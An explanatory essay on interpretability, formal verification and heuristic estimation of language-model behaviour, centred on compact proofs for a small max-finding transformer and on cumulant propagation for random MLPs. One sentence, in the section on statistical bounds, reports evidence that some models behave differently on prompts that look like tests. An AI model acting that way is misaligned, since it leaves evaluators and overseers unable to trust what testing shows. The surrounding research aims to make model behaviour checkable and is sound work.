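# What can and cannot be established about a language model from its weights

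## What a next-token predictor computes and what it would mean to characterise it

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a mathematical function from text to probabilities. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Almost all such models are transformers, a neural-network design from 2017. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers set by training, can read each one and recompute every intermediate value for any input. Yet nobody can work out from the weights most of what a large model will do. Researchers have proved a few properties of very small transformers, estimated others, and partly explained how some commercial models produce some of their answers. Comparing these results requires some understanding of the function and of what counts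 as knowing something about it.

### From tokens to probabilities

A model that predicts one token at a time also assigns a probability to a whole text. For a text of three tokens $a$, $b$ and $c$ the chain rule of probability gives

$$P(a,b,c)=P(a)\,P(b\mid a)\,P(c\mid a,b),$$

and every further token adds one more factor of the same form, so it is enough to supply each factor on the right. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the steps by which a transformer computes one such factor.

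A next-token predictor first converts each token of the prompt into a vector by looking up its row in an embedding matrix, which has one row of $d$ numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The network must also represent the token's position in the prompt, and the simplest designs do this by adding a second learned vector for that position. The result is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the vector that runs through the network and to which every layer adds its output.

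A layer makes two additions. The first comes from attention, which moves information between positions. An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel, and each head uses learned matrices to turn the vector at every position into a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, all of length $d_h$. For position $i$ the head compares its query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and converts the scores into weights:

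$$a_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_{j\le i}\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right).$$

Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights are positive and sum to 1. The head then takes the sum of the value vectors using these weights, multiplies it by an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream at position $i$.

The other addition comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which treats each position separately. It computes $g(xW_{\text{in}})W_{\text{out}}$, where $g$ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each number that comes out of $g$ is the activation of one neuron. (Before each block the network also rescales the vector to a standard size, a step called layer normalisation.) Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, unroll all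 these additions into one sum for a network of $L$ layers:

$$x^{L}=x^{0}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\mathrm{Attn}^{l}+\mathrm{MLP}^{l}\right).$$

Finally, an unembedding matrix turns the last position's vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

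A program produces text by drawing one token at random according to these probabilities, appending it to the prompt and running the network again on the longer sequence. Each run of the network is called a forward pass, so a 500-token reply takes 500 forward passes.

### Why the weights do not settle the matter

Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares language model researchers to a neuroscientist with a perfect map of someone's brain and an electrode on every neuron. Even with all that data, the researchers can't predict how a model will respond to a new prompt. This is partly because no one chooses what a given weight is for. The weights start as random numbers, and after each of trillions of attempts to predict the next word, an algorithm adjusts them to make the correct answer slightly more likely.

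Repeating a forward pass exactly takes some care in practice, because commercial services can return different outputs for the same prompt. Willison (2025), discussing work by Thinking Machines Lab, attributes most of this variation to server load. A server processes requests in batches whose size varies with traffic, and a different batch size can change the order of additions and hence the rounding. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that removes this variation, with an average slowdown of about 34%. With a fixed random seed, the software can also repeat randomly sampled text. Predicting a model's outputs would still be difficult even if every server worked this way.

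What makes it hard is the number of inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a prompt of 1,000 positions there are

$$100{,}000^{1000}=(10^{5})^{1000}=10^{5000}$$

possible prompts. A machine that had run $10^{18}$ forward passes every second since the Big Bang would have got through about $4\times10^{35}$ of them. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but leaving the gibberish out does not help much: if only ten tokens made sense at each position, $10^{1000}$ prompts would remain.

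The table of a language model's inputs and outputs grows exponentially with the length of the input, so nobody will ever fill it in. Programmers face the same problem when they reverse engineer a compiled program without its source code, but they often succeed because the compiled code is a description of the program's behaviour that does not grow exponentially with the input. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal note from 2022, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah hopes for the same with neural networks. A model's weights may number hundreds of billions, but they are finite, and in one sense they already characterise the model completely. People lack a way to use the weights to get answers about many inputs with less computation than running the model on each one.

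Several things make a next-token predictor's computation hard to characterise. The layers are nonlinear, so the effect of a change in one place depends on the values in many others. The weights come from training rather than human design, so they have no variable names and may not follow a tidy plan. A feature, which is a property of the input that the network represents, tends to be spread over many neurons, and each neuron tends to take part in many features. This may be because the network represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Each token the model generates also becomes part of its input, so one unlikely token early in a reply alters every later forward pass.

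### Four kinds of result

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) looks for mathematical explanations of what networks do. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives a toy example that is unrelated to language but small enough to show different kinds of knowledge about a mechanism. The example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE, so there are 256 possible input patterns. The output seems to be TRUE for every input.

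Checking all 256 input patterns proves that the circuit always outputs TRUE. Someone could instead try 50 patterns at random, see TRUE every time, and conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 6% of patterns give FALSE. Without running the circuit at all, they could estimate that it outputs TRUE 75% of the time, because the last gate is an OR and an OR gate with random inputs gives TRUE three times in four. Accounting for the arrangement of the NOT gates raises that estimate to 78%. Someone who studies the diagram closely can also see that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half. One of the two halves is therefore always TRUE, which explains why the output can never be FALSE. These four approaches differ much more for a language model.

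**Proof, or sound bound.** Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a general form for claims about average performance:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(l,M(t))\right]\ge b.$$

Here $M(t)$ is the model's output on input $t$, $l$ is the correct answer, $f$ is a score (say 1 for right and 0 for wrong), and the average runs over a stated distribution of inputs. A program computes $b$ from the weights, and a separate mathematical argument shows that $b$ cannot exceed the true average for any weights. The bound "accuracy is at least 0%" is sound for every model and takes no work, but it is vacuous. Running the model on every input gives the exact average, but soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. A useful proof must give a tighter bound than the first method and take less computation than the second. Shortening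 the proof makes the bound more pessimistic, because the prover must assume the worst about every part of the network that the argument leaves unexplained.

To get a **statistical bound**, one draws inputs from a stated distribution, runs the model on them, and infers how it performs on the rest of that distribution, with a stated probability of being wrong. If $N$ independent runs show no failure, the failure rate is below roughly $3/N$ with 95% confidence. A million clean runs are therefore consistent with one failure in every 330,000 prompts, which a popular service might receive in minutes. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses sampling as its baseline for estimating averages. In its setting, sampling needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs for a typical error of $\varepsilon$, so each extra decimal place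 takes a hundred times as many runs. The inference also fails if the sample does not resemble real use, and Barez and colleagues point to evidence that some models behave differently on prompts that look like a test.

A **heuristic estimate** is a reasoned best guess without a guarantee. ARC's approach is to assume there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, but treating the digits as random gives 1/10, and few mathematicians would doubt it. In a research update, ARC compares a heuristic estimator with a proof verifier. The verifier takes a statement and a purported proof and checks whether the proof is valid, whereas the estimator takes a mathematical expression and some arguments about it and returns a number. New arguments can change that number, as they changed the guess for the circuit from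 75% to 78%. A mechanistic estimate is a heuristic estimate of a network's average behaviour, based on arguments that come from its weights. It has to be close to the truth but need not be backed by a theorem, so confidence in the method rests largely on cases where somebody can check the answer.

A **human explanation** is an account that a person can follow, such as "the network finds the largest number by giving larger numbers more attention". It has to let the person predict what the network does on new inputs and what happens when someone alters its parts. It also has to be faithful, meaning it must match what the network computes. Plausibility doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. Barez and colleagues warn that an explanation may identify a real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

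ARC proposes scoring explanations in bits by adding the number of arbitrary-looking coincidences in the explanation to the surprise that remains after accepting it. With no explanation of the circuit's behaviour, the total is 256 bits, one for each pattern. Noticing the final OR gate reduces the total to about 107, and the full account of the two halves reduces it to 23. By this measure, even a lookup table can be a good enough explanation of facts a network has memorised, if no alternative has a lower total.

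### Three meanings of "without running it"

Knowing something about a model "without running it" can mean different things. In the strict sense, it means that nobody computes a forward pass. For instance, one can multiply the embedding matrix by an attention head's value and output matrices and then by the unembedding matrix. The product is a table with a row and a column for every vocabulary token. Each entry gives the direct effect, through that head, of attention to one token on the logit of another, before attention weighting and normalisation. This calculation requires no prompt, but it leaves out everything other layers do with the head's output.

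More often the phrase means passing a whole set of inputs through the network at once. For example, if a ReLU neuron's input lies between −1 and 1, its output lies between 0 and 1. Calculating the output at the two endpoints is enough to establish this for infinitely many inputs. If the input instead follows a standard normal distribution, the average output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, about 0.40, and we can calculate this without sampling. Wu and colleagues do this kind of distributional calculation for entire networks, carrying an approximate description of the distribution from layer to layer. Some of the proofs by Gross and colleagues use relaxed inputs, which are artificial sequences that each represent many real ones.

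In the weakest sense, people do run the model on some inputs, then draw conclusions about inputs they haven't tried. All statistical bounds work this way, and so do most human explanations, which researchers usually find by watching the network's activations on chosen prompts. A proof can also work this way if an argument shows that the tested inputs include the worst cases.

The certainty of a result is therefore separate from the number of runs it took. The brute-force proof gives complete certainty and requires running the model on every input, while a mechanistic estimate may need no sampled runs and come with no guarantee.

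### Two research programmes

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes its most ambitious goal as a complete specification of what a network computes, possibly as explicit as pseudocode. Barez and colleagues define the field more broadly, requiring that the work examine a network's internals and support causal claims by intervening on them, for example by switching a component off. Many researchers in the field now settle for partial understanding that helps them monitor or steer a model.

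Formal verification aims to prove that a particular network has a precisely stated property on a precisely stated set or distribution of inputs. This requires a specification, which is easy to write for "outputs the largest number" and much harder for "gives no dangerous advice", but it doesn't require anyone to understand why the network has the property. Hardness results prove that some instances of such problems are intractable, but they don't establish whether verifying a given network is one of those instances.

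ARC considers provable guarantees unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks, because a proof has to bound every interaction between parts of the network, including those incidental to the behaviour in question. Gross and colleagues similarly report that small errors that look like noise can compound in the worst case until the bound is vacuous. They still propose combining proofs with reverse-engineering, using the structure it finds to make the proofs shorter. They tried this on transformers small enough that they could check the results against exact answers computed by brute force.

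## Proving the accuracy of a transformer that finds the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each number is one token, so the models have a vocabulary of 64 tokens and 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. A computer can run a model on every input, and four was the longest sequence for which the researchers found this feasible. The exact accuracy averages 0.9992 across the 151 models.

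### How the model finds the largest number

The model has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP or layer normalisation. It has a 32-dimensional residual stream and 8,320 weights. Training each model used 384,000 random sequences, about 2.3% of the number of possible inputs, and took less than an hour on one processor.

With only one layer, the whole model fits into one formula. Let $x$ be a matrix with one row for each position, containing a 1 in the column of that position's token and zeros elsewhere, and let $x_q$ be its last row. $E$ is the embedding matrix, $P$ holds the position vectors, $Q$, $K$, $V$ and $O$ are the head's query, key, value and output matrices, $U$ is the unembedding matrix, and $d=32$. The 64 logits at the last position are

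$$\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\underbrace{(x_qE+P_q)\,QK^{\top}(xE+P)^{\top}}_{\text{QK circuit}}/\sqrt d\Big)\cdot\underbrace{(xE+P)\,VOU}_{\text{OV circuit}}+\underbrace{(x_qE+P_q)\,U}_{\text{direct path}}.$$

The QK circuit gives each position a score, which softmax turns into a share of attention. The OV circuit determines how attention to a token changes the logits. The direct path is the last token's effect on the logits through the residual stream, bypassing the head.

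Most of these products do not depend on the input, so one can multiply them out in advance. Gross and colleagues add the average position vector to the token embeddings and obtain five tables. Three 64-by-64 tables hold the attention scores between tokens, the effect on the logits of attending to each token, and the direct path. Two smaller tables hold the remaining effect of a token's position.

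The researchers read the attention table using singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple tables, each the product of one column and one row, ordered from largest to smallest. The first component of the attention table has a size of about 7,800, and the second only about 13. In the first component, the score hardly depends on the last number in the sequence and rises by about 1.24 each time the number being scored increases by one. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so each number receives about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. In the sequence (10, 40, 38, 5), the 40 gets about 92% of the attention and the 38 gets nearly all the rest. The largest number gets a smaller share when the others are close to it. In (39, 40, 39, 39), the 40 gets only about 53%.

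The second table copies the number that receives attention. Attention to 40 raises the logit for 40 more than any other logit, and the same holds for every number above roughly 6. The only sequences this rule doesn't cover are those made up entirely of smaller numbers, about 0.01% of the total. The direct path and the position tables have small entries, and setting the positional attention scores to zero changed average accuracy by at most 0.0001. The algorithm is to attend more to larger numbers and copy what is attended to.

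### What a proof consists of here

Each proof combines a general theorem, which applies to all 151 models, with a calculation on one model's weights. The theorem is short compared with the weights, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by its calculation. They report how the calculation grows with the size of the vocabulary, the model and the sequence, and estimate the number of arithmetic operations. They measure tightness by dividing the bound by the true accuracy. They compare 102 proof strategies on these measures.

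All of these proofs have a gap, because the theorems concern exact real numbers and the computer works with rounded ones. Gross and colleagues expect existing methods to bound the difference but leave that to future work.

### From every sequence to a cubic number of cases

The brute-force proof runs the model on all 16.8 million sequences and counts the correct answers. It takes about $2^{47}$ (140 trillion) operations and uses no knowledge of the model's algorithm.

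A proof that requires less computation uses the fact that the attention head's output is a weighted average, which can't be worse than the worst of the values being averaged. A crude version of this argument gives an accuracy bound of 0%, because its worst case puts all the attention on a wrong number. Gross and colleagues prove a finer version that fixes the largest number and the last number and varies only the others. For (10, 40, 38, 5), they need to check only (10, 40, 10, 5) and (38, 40, 38, 5), assuming the least favourable effects of position. If the model answers 40 in both cases, it also answers 40 for the original sequence.

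The proof therefore only needs to consider sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, and 64³ is about 262,000. Each case takes little computation, because the five tables are ready and little remains except a softmax over four scores. The whole proof takes about $2^{25}$ operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and the average lower bound on accuracy is 0.9531. This is 4.6 percentage points below the models' actual accuracy because the proof doesn't count sequences that the models answer correctly but for which one of the worst-case variants fails.

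The saving matters more for longer sequences. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations, $2^{70}$ times as many as it took to train the 2020 language model GPT-3. The cubic proof takes under two minutes and gives an average lower bound of 88.4% on accuracy. Accuracy estimated by sampling is about 99.5%, so the bound is about 11 points lower, but it is guaranteed. The proof also bounds accuracy on separate groups of inputs, and these bounds can be reweighted to get a bound for a different input distribution. Random sampling can't support this reweighting for groups the sample missed.

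### Using the algorithm to shorten the proof further

To take less than cubic time, a proof cannot examine every combination of largest, last and third number. It can skip some because a number far below the largest gets almost no attention, so what the head copies from it hardly matters. Gross and colleagues choose a gap, typically between 1 and 5, and treat all numbers at least that far below the largest as one case, assuming the most harmful of them. The proof counts sequences with another number inside the gap as errors. These make up about 6.9% of sequences for the model they studied most closely.

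The researchers' measure of proof length counts the computation needed to check a proof, but not the computation needed to find good gaps. The simplest way to find them takes longer than the brute-force proof, though they think this search would be easy to speed up.

Treating the direct path and the head separately reduces the computation further. Checking them together means going through every combination of largest number, last number and wrong answer. Finding the worst case for each separately requires checking only pairs of these values, but the two worst cases may never occur in the same sequence. A naive version of this method lowers the average accuracy bound to 0.349.

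Splitting the sum in a better way recovers about half of the loss in the accuracy bound. Suppose one term is within 0.1 of 10 for odd numbers and within 0.1 of −10 for even ones, and a second term is the reverse. Their sum never falls below −0.2, but adding their separate minimums gives −20.2. If, for each number, the prover first moves the average of one term into the other, the large parts cancel and the lower bound on the sum is no worse than −0.4. This raises the average accuracy bound to 0.702 and takes about $2^{21}$ operations.

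The proof can save more computation by not multiplying out the attention table. It computes the first component exactly, which makes attention grow with the size of the number, and bounds the remainder in a way that takes little compute. This is the first step that uses the explanation "attend more to larger numbers". The same method works on the direct path.

| Proof strategy | Average bound | Operations |
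|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 0.9992 | $2^{47}$ |
| Cubic | 0.9531 | $2^{25}$ |
| Sub-cubic, with averages moved between terms | 0.702 | $2^{21}$ |
| Sub-cubic, with separate worst cases | 0.349 | $2^{21}$ |
| Main components of attention table, better bound on remainder | 0.675 | $2^{22}$ |
| Main components of attention table, remainder never multiplied out | 0.316 | $2^{21}$ |
| Main components of direct path, better bound on remainder | 0.633 | $2^{21}$ |
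| Main components of direct path, remainder bounded by singular values | 0.0000034 | $2^{21}$ |

The later strategies shorten parts of the calculation that would matter in a larger model, but they do not reduce the operation count at this size. Even in a larger model, the copying table would limit the savings, because Gross and colleagues found no way to verify it without multiplying it out.

The proofs in the last two rows take about the same amount of computation but give very different bounds. Both approximate the direct path and differ only in how they limit the error. A bound of 3.4 in a million covers about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. There are 64 sequences that repeat one number four times, so the proof probably covers most of those and nothing else, since the head can't attend to a wrong number when all four are the same.

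### Pessimal ablation and structureless error

Interpretability researchers often test an explanation by ablation, which means replacing the parts of the model it leaves out with zeros or average values and checking whether the model still works. The model passed such a test when its positional attention scores were set to zero. That result can't serve as a step in a proof, because the real positional scores might still cause an error on some sequence. Gross and colleagues describe their proofs as *pessimal ablation*, which sets every unexplained part to the values that would hurt accuracy most. To keep the number of settings manageable, they apply it to relaxed inputs, such as the sequences with only three distinct numbers.

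Pessimal ablation is harder to apply when an unexplained part is a product of several matrices. The attention table is the product of four matrices: the query-side embeddings, the query matrix, the key matrix and the key-side embeddings. After the researchers remove the main components from each, the remaining matrices look like noise. Multiplying them out for the most closely studied model shows that their combined effect is small, with scores in the same row differing by at most 1.85. A proof that avoids the full multiplication has to bound this difference in some other way.

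For two matrices $A$ and $B$, one such bound is

$$\max_{r,i,j}\big[(AB)_{ri}-(AB)_{rj}\big]\le\max_r\sum_k|A_{rk}|\,\max_{i,j}(B_{ki}-B_{kj}).$$

The method uses differences within a row because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change softmax's output. The bound loses accuracy because it takes absolute values, adding the sizes of positive and negative terms that mostly cancel in the real product. When Gross and colleagues multiply out part of the product first, the method gives 5.67. It gives 97 when they apply it repeatedly without multiplying any of the matrices. A cruder bound takes the square root of the sum of squared entries in each matrix and multiplies the results, which leads to 2,732.

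Before the division by $\sqrt{32}$, increasing a number by one raises its attention score by about 7. The true error is about a quarter of that increase, and a bound of 5.67 is also smaller than it. With a bound of 97, the prover must allow for noise that cancels out a difference of 14 between two numbers. A bound of 2,732 corresponds to a difference of almost 400, but the numbers differ by at most 63, so this bound can't rule out that the head attends more to 0 than to 63.

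Gross and colleagues say a proof has "compounding structureless error" when it adds up errors that would cancel in reality. This can happen more often in a network with more matrices. Gross and colleagues see it as the main obstacle to short proofs about larger networks.

Gross and colleagues suggest using the quality of a proof to grade an explanation, so a poor accuracy bound would suggest that people have missed something. Some evidence within individual proof strategies supports this. Models whose attention table is closer to a single component get tighter bounds at the same proof length, although in the clearest case this accounts for only about 41% of the variation between models. Across all strategies, the trend reverses because the proofs that use the most understanding also compress the model most and lose more detail.

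The same researchers also speculate that the cancellation of noise often has no short explanation that a person could follow. If so, a poor bound may come from a network that people understand well, plus noise that cancels for no particular reason. The proof alone cannot show whether this is the cause or whether the explanation has a gap. In this model, the brute-force results answer the question by showing that the noise does almost no damage.

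### Later proofs and the distance to a language model

The follow-up work studied models with MLPs. *Modular addition* works like adding hours on a clock, so with 12 hours, 9 plus 5 is 2. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) examines a network trained on this task and finds that its MLP approximates an integral. Each neuron gives the value of a function at one angle, and the weighted sum over neurons approximates the area under the curve, much as adding up the areas of thin rectangles would.

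That explanation leads to a proof because the function's slope is at most 2, so at a distance $\delta$ from a neuron's angle the approximation is off by at most $2\delta$. Adding up these errors gives a single bound that holds for every pair of numbers the network might add, and the time to compute it grows linearly with the number of parameters. The result bounds the MLP's output, not the accuracy of the whole network, but it shows that a compact proof can cover a nonlinear layer without becoming vacuous.

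A group operation is a rule for combining two elements of a set that obeys some of the laws of ordinary addition. Examples include modular addition and following one reordering of a deck of cards with another. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) wrote compact proofs for networks trained on such tasks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) report in *Evaluating Explanations* that two earlier teams had given explanations of the same network that looked valid but contradicted each other. Turning each explanation into a proof gives a way to compare them, since a more faithful explanation should yield a tighter bound on accuracy for the same amount of computation.

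Another approach is to change the network. In episode 40 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Gross described projects that use further training to suppress the noise, in the hope of producing networks that people can prove things about. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list a paper on this by Jaburi, Mehta, Noubir and Gross as forthcoming. Such a proof would apply only to the retrained network, so its value would depend on whether that network still did its job. In slides on their work, Gross and colleagues also suggest sampling or heuristic arguments, which would consider a typical case instead of the worst case and would give up the guarantee.

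The first obstacles to extending the cubic proof to a language model are architecture and task, rather than size. The computation grows roughly as the cube of the vocabulary times the square of the sequence length. For 100,000 tokens and 1,000 positions, it would take about $10^{21}$ operations, well below the roughly $3\times10^{23}$ used to train GPT-3. But the proof relies on a single attention layer whose output goes straight to the logits, and on a task that only requires picking one item from a list. In a language model, each head's output feeds into later heads and MLPs, and layer normalisation rescales the vectors in between. Errors can then compound from layer to layer, and Gross and colleagues list the resulting exponential growth as an open problem. Superposition adds more noise, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models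 that have it.

The theorem also requires an exact score and an exact distribution of inputs. For a language model, the score could be the probability the model gives to the actual next token instead of accuracy, and Gross and colleagues show that their method extends to this kind of score with little extra work. The score would then be averaged over all the text the model might be given, and nobody has a formula for that distribution. A fixed collection of documents could replace it, but running the model on those documents already gives the exact score, and a theorem about them would not cover any other text.

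## Estimating the average output of a random network without running it

If 10,000 unexplained terms in a network each add or subtract 0.01, a proof has to allow for a sum of 100, but the sum will typically be around 1 if the signs are unrelated. ARC would use 1 as its estimate until someone finds a reason for the signs to agree. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu asked whether a general method exists for making such estimates and introduced a technique called cumulant propagation. Wu and colleagues have since developed it into an estimator that beats sampling on some random networks.

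ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how knowledge of a network's structure can replace running it. Suppose a program checks a model's outputs and raises an alarm only if three conditions all hold. If each condition holds for one output in a million and the three are independent, the probability of an alarm is $10^{-6}\times10^{-6}\times10^{-6}=10^{-18}$. Estimating this by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs, whereas estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million. But if the conditions are not independent, for instance because they share a cause, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

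ARC has no formal definition of a "mechanistic" estimate, but it gives a test case that distinguishes such estimates from sampling. In this case, there is an argument that a network's average output is 0, and nothing else is known about the network's structure. The network is then run on 100 of the $2^n$ possible inputs and outputs 1 every time. Sampling would now put the average near 1, whereas a mechanistic estimator should return $100/2^n$, because nothing in the known structure connects those 100 inputs to the others. A mechanistic estimator may therefore run the network, but it may not generalise from the runs. Cumulant propagation does not run the network.

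### One neuron by hand

Wu and colleagues study MLPs with $n$ inputs, $n$ outputs and $L$ hidden layers of $n$ neurons each. They draw every weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $2/n$. They then hold the weights fixed and estimate each output's average over inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. Most earlier theory of wide random networks instead fixes an input and averages over the weights, which gives no information about a particular network.

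A first-layer neuron adds up normally distributed inputs, so its total $z$ is also normal. With weights of 0.6 and 0.8 on two inputs, the variance of $z$ is $0.36+0.64=1$. The mean after ReLU is again $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, which comes from the integral

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(z)]=\int_0^\infty z\,\frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dz=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx0.399.$$

The squared output equals $z^2$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so it averages $1/2$. The variance is therefore

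$$\frac12-\frac{1}{2\pi}\approx0.341.$$

Both values are exact, and the method is exact for any network with one hidden layer.

Errors start in the second layer. Suppose a neuron there subtracts one such output from another that is independent of it. The difference has mean 0 and variance 0.682. Treating it as normal gives an estimated average after the second ReLU of $\sqrt{0.682}\times0.399\approx0.329$. The true average is $1/(2\sqrt\pi)\approx0.282$. The estimate is 17% too high because the difference is not normal. For example, it is exactly zero a quarter of the time. A sum of hundreds of such terms is usually much closer to normal than a difference of two, which is why the method works better on wide networks.

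### Cumulant propagation

To reduce the remaining error, Wu and colleagues track how far the distribution at each layer departs from a normal one. They do this with cumulants, which are defined by their relation to ordinary averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[X_{i_1}\cdots X_{i_k}]=\sum_{\pi}\prod_{S\in\pi}\kappa[X_{i_s}:s\in S].$$

The sum runs over every way $\pi$ of splitting the $k$ variables into groups. Two variables can share a group or be in separate groups, so $\mathbb{E}[XY]=\kappa[X,Y]+\kappa[X]\,\kappa[Y]$. First-order cumulants are therefore means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. For a normal distribution, all cumulants of third and higher order are zero. The ReLU neuron above has a third cumulant of about 0.33, because its distribution has a long tail on only one side.

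The algorithm starts from the inputs, which have variances of 1 and no other nonzero cumulants. Multiplying by a weight matrix $W$ turns the means $\mu$ into $W\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ into $W\Sigma W^\top$. In general, a cumulant of order $k$ is multiplied by $k$ copies of $W$. This multiplication introduces no new error.

The activation function is harder to handle. Wu and colleagues rewrite it as a Hermite expansion, which is a sum of polynomials chosen to be uncorrelated with one another when the input is normal. For ReLU and a standard normal input, it begins

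$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\approx0.399+0.5\,z+0.199\,(z^2-1)+\cdots$$

A general formula combines these coefficients with the cumulants going in to give the cumulants coming out. The algorithm keeps cumulants up to some order $K$ and drops the smaller terms. For two standard normal inputs with correlation $\rho$, the covariance after ReLU is

$$0.25\,\rho+0.080\,\rho^2+\cdots$$

In a random network of width 256, the correlation between two different neurons is on the order of $1/\sqrt{256}=1/16$. At that correlation, the first term gives 0.0156, and the exact value is 0.0159. But a neuron's correlation with itself is 1, and there the first term gives 0.25, while the true variance is 0.341. Widening the network does not reduce this error.

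Cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once therefore need separate treatment. Wu and colleagues expand the powers of the activation function as well as the function itself. For $K=2$, they calculate each variance as in the one-neuron example and use the shortcut only for pairs of different neurons. When $K$ is odd, they also carry forward one number that summarises the repeated entries of order $K+1$. For $K=1$, this number is the sum of all the variances. When they removed both corrections, the error no longer fell as the network got wider.

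Going to higher orders takes much more computation and memory. A layer of 256 neurons has a table of 65,536 cumulants at second order, 16.8 million at third and 4.3 billion at fourth. For a layer of $n$ neurons and a highest order $K$ of three or more, Wu and colleagues found a way to factorise the highest-order table so that it stores $n^{K-1}$ numbers instead of $n^K$. This makes the algorithm about $n$ times faster without changing its answer.

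### Results on wide networks

Each forward pass takes about $n^2$ operations, so sampling to a typical error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ operations. Wu and colleagues prove that factorised cumulant propagation can reach the same accuracy in time of order $n/\varepsilon^2$, provided the target $\varepsilon^2$ is at most of order $1/n^2$.

The theorem holds for a fixed depth as the width grows. It requires polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, though Wu and colleagues expect the proof to extend to it. The weights must be independent and normally distributed. The error is averaged over all the networks one might draw, so the theorem, unlike the bounds of Gross and colleagues, guarantees nothing about a particular network.

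The experiments tested five random ReLU networks at each size, using averages over 17 billion sampled inputs as the reference. At width 256 and two hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for the same number of operations. With four hidden layers, the factor was mostly between 10 and 100, and sometimes higher. With eight, the fourth-order version did worse than sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised the code for hardware.

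The advantage over sampling is largest for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that gives 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a small probability. Using about as much compute as 5,700 samples, third-order propagation estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a relative error below 30%. That many samples would almost always contain no such event.

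Sampling error does not grow with depth, but the error of cumulant propagation does. Wu and colleagues conjecture that, relative to the variance of a single run, it is at most

$$c_K\left(\frac{L}{n}\right)^K,$$

where $c_K$ depends only on $K$. The conjecture comes from a heuristic analysis, and measured errors roughly follow it in the deeper test networks. At third order, doubling the depth would multiply the error by eight. Doubling the width too would cancel that, but the basic algorithm would then cost 32 times as much, against eight times for a forward pass.

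A large language model is not especially deep by this measure. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so $L/n$ is 1/128, the same as in the two-layer test networks. But the conjecture does not cover GPT-3, because it has attention, a residual stream and trained weights.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC believes that something similar is possible for every network. Its matching sampling principle states that each architecture has a mechanistic estimator $\mathbb{G}$ which, given the weights $\theta$ and a suitable explanation $\pi$, does at least as well as sampling in about the same time:

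$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x\,M_\theta(c,x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the error from averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples. The input is split into a context $c$ and a remainder $x$ so that there is a different average to estimate for each context, and a $\pi$ of limited length cannot list them all. If there were only one average, $\pi$ could contain it.

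ARC asks only that the estimator match sampling, because some behaviour has no structure to exploit. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits but its output depends only on the first ten, in a way that is effectively random. An explanation can show that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, but the estimator still has to check all 1,024 patterns of the first ten. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling even in such cases would comfortably beat it on trained networks, which have much more structure.

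The principle allows the explanation $\pi$ to be as long as the weights, up to a constant factor, and doesn't require it to be readable by a person. ARC expects most networks to contain structure too complicated for people to fully understand, so it wants an algorithm to use the explanation instead. This approach differs from most mechanistic interpretability, and it means nobody could check such an explanation by reading it.

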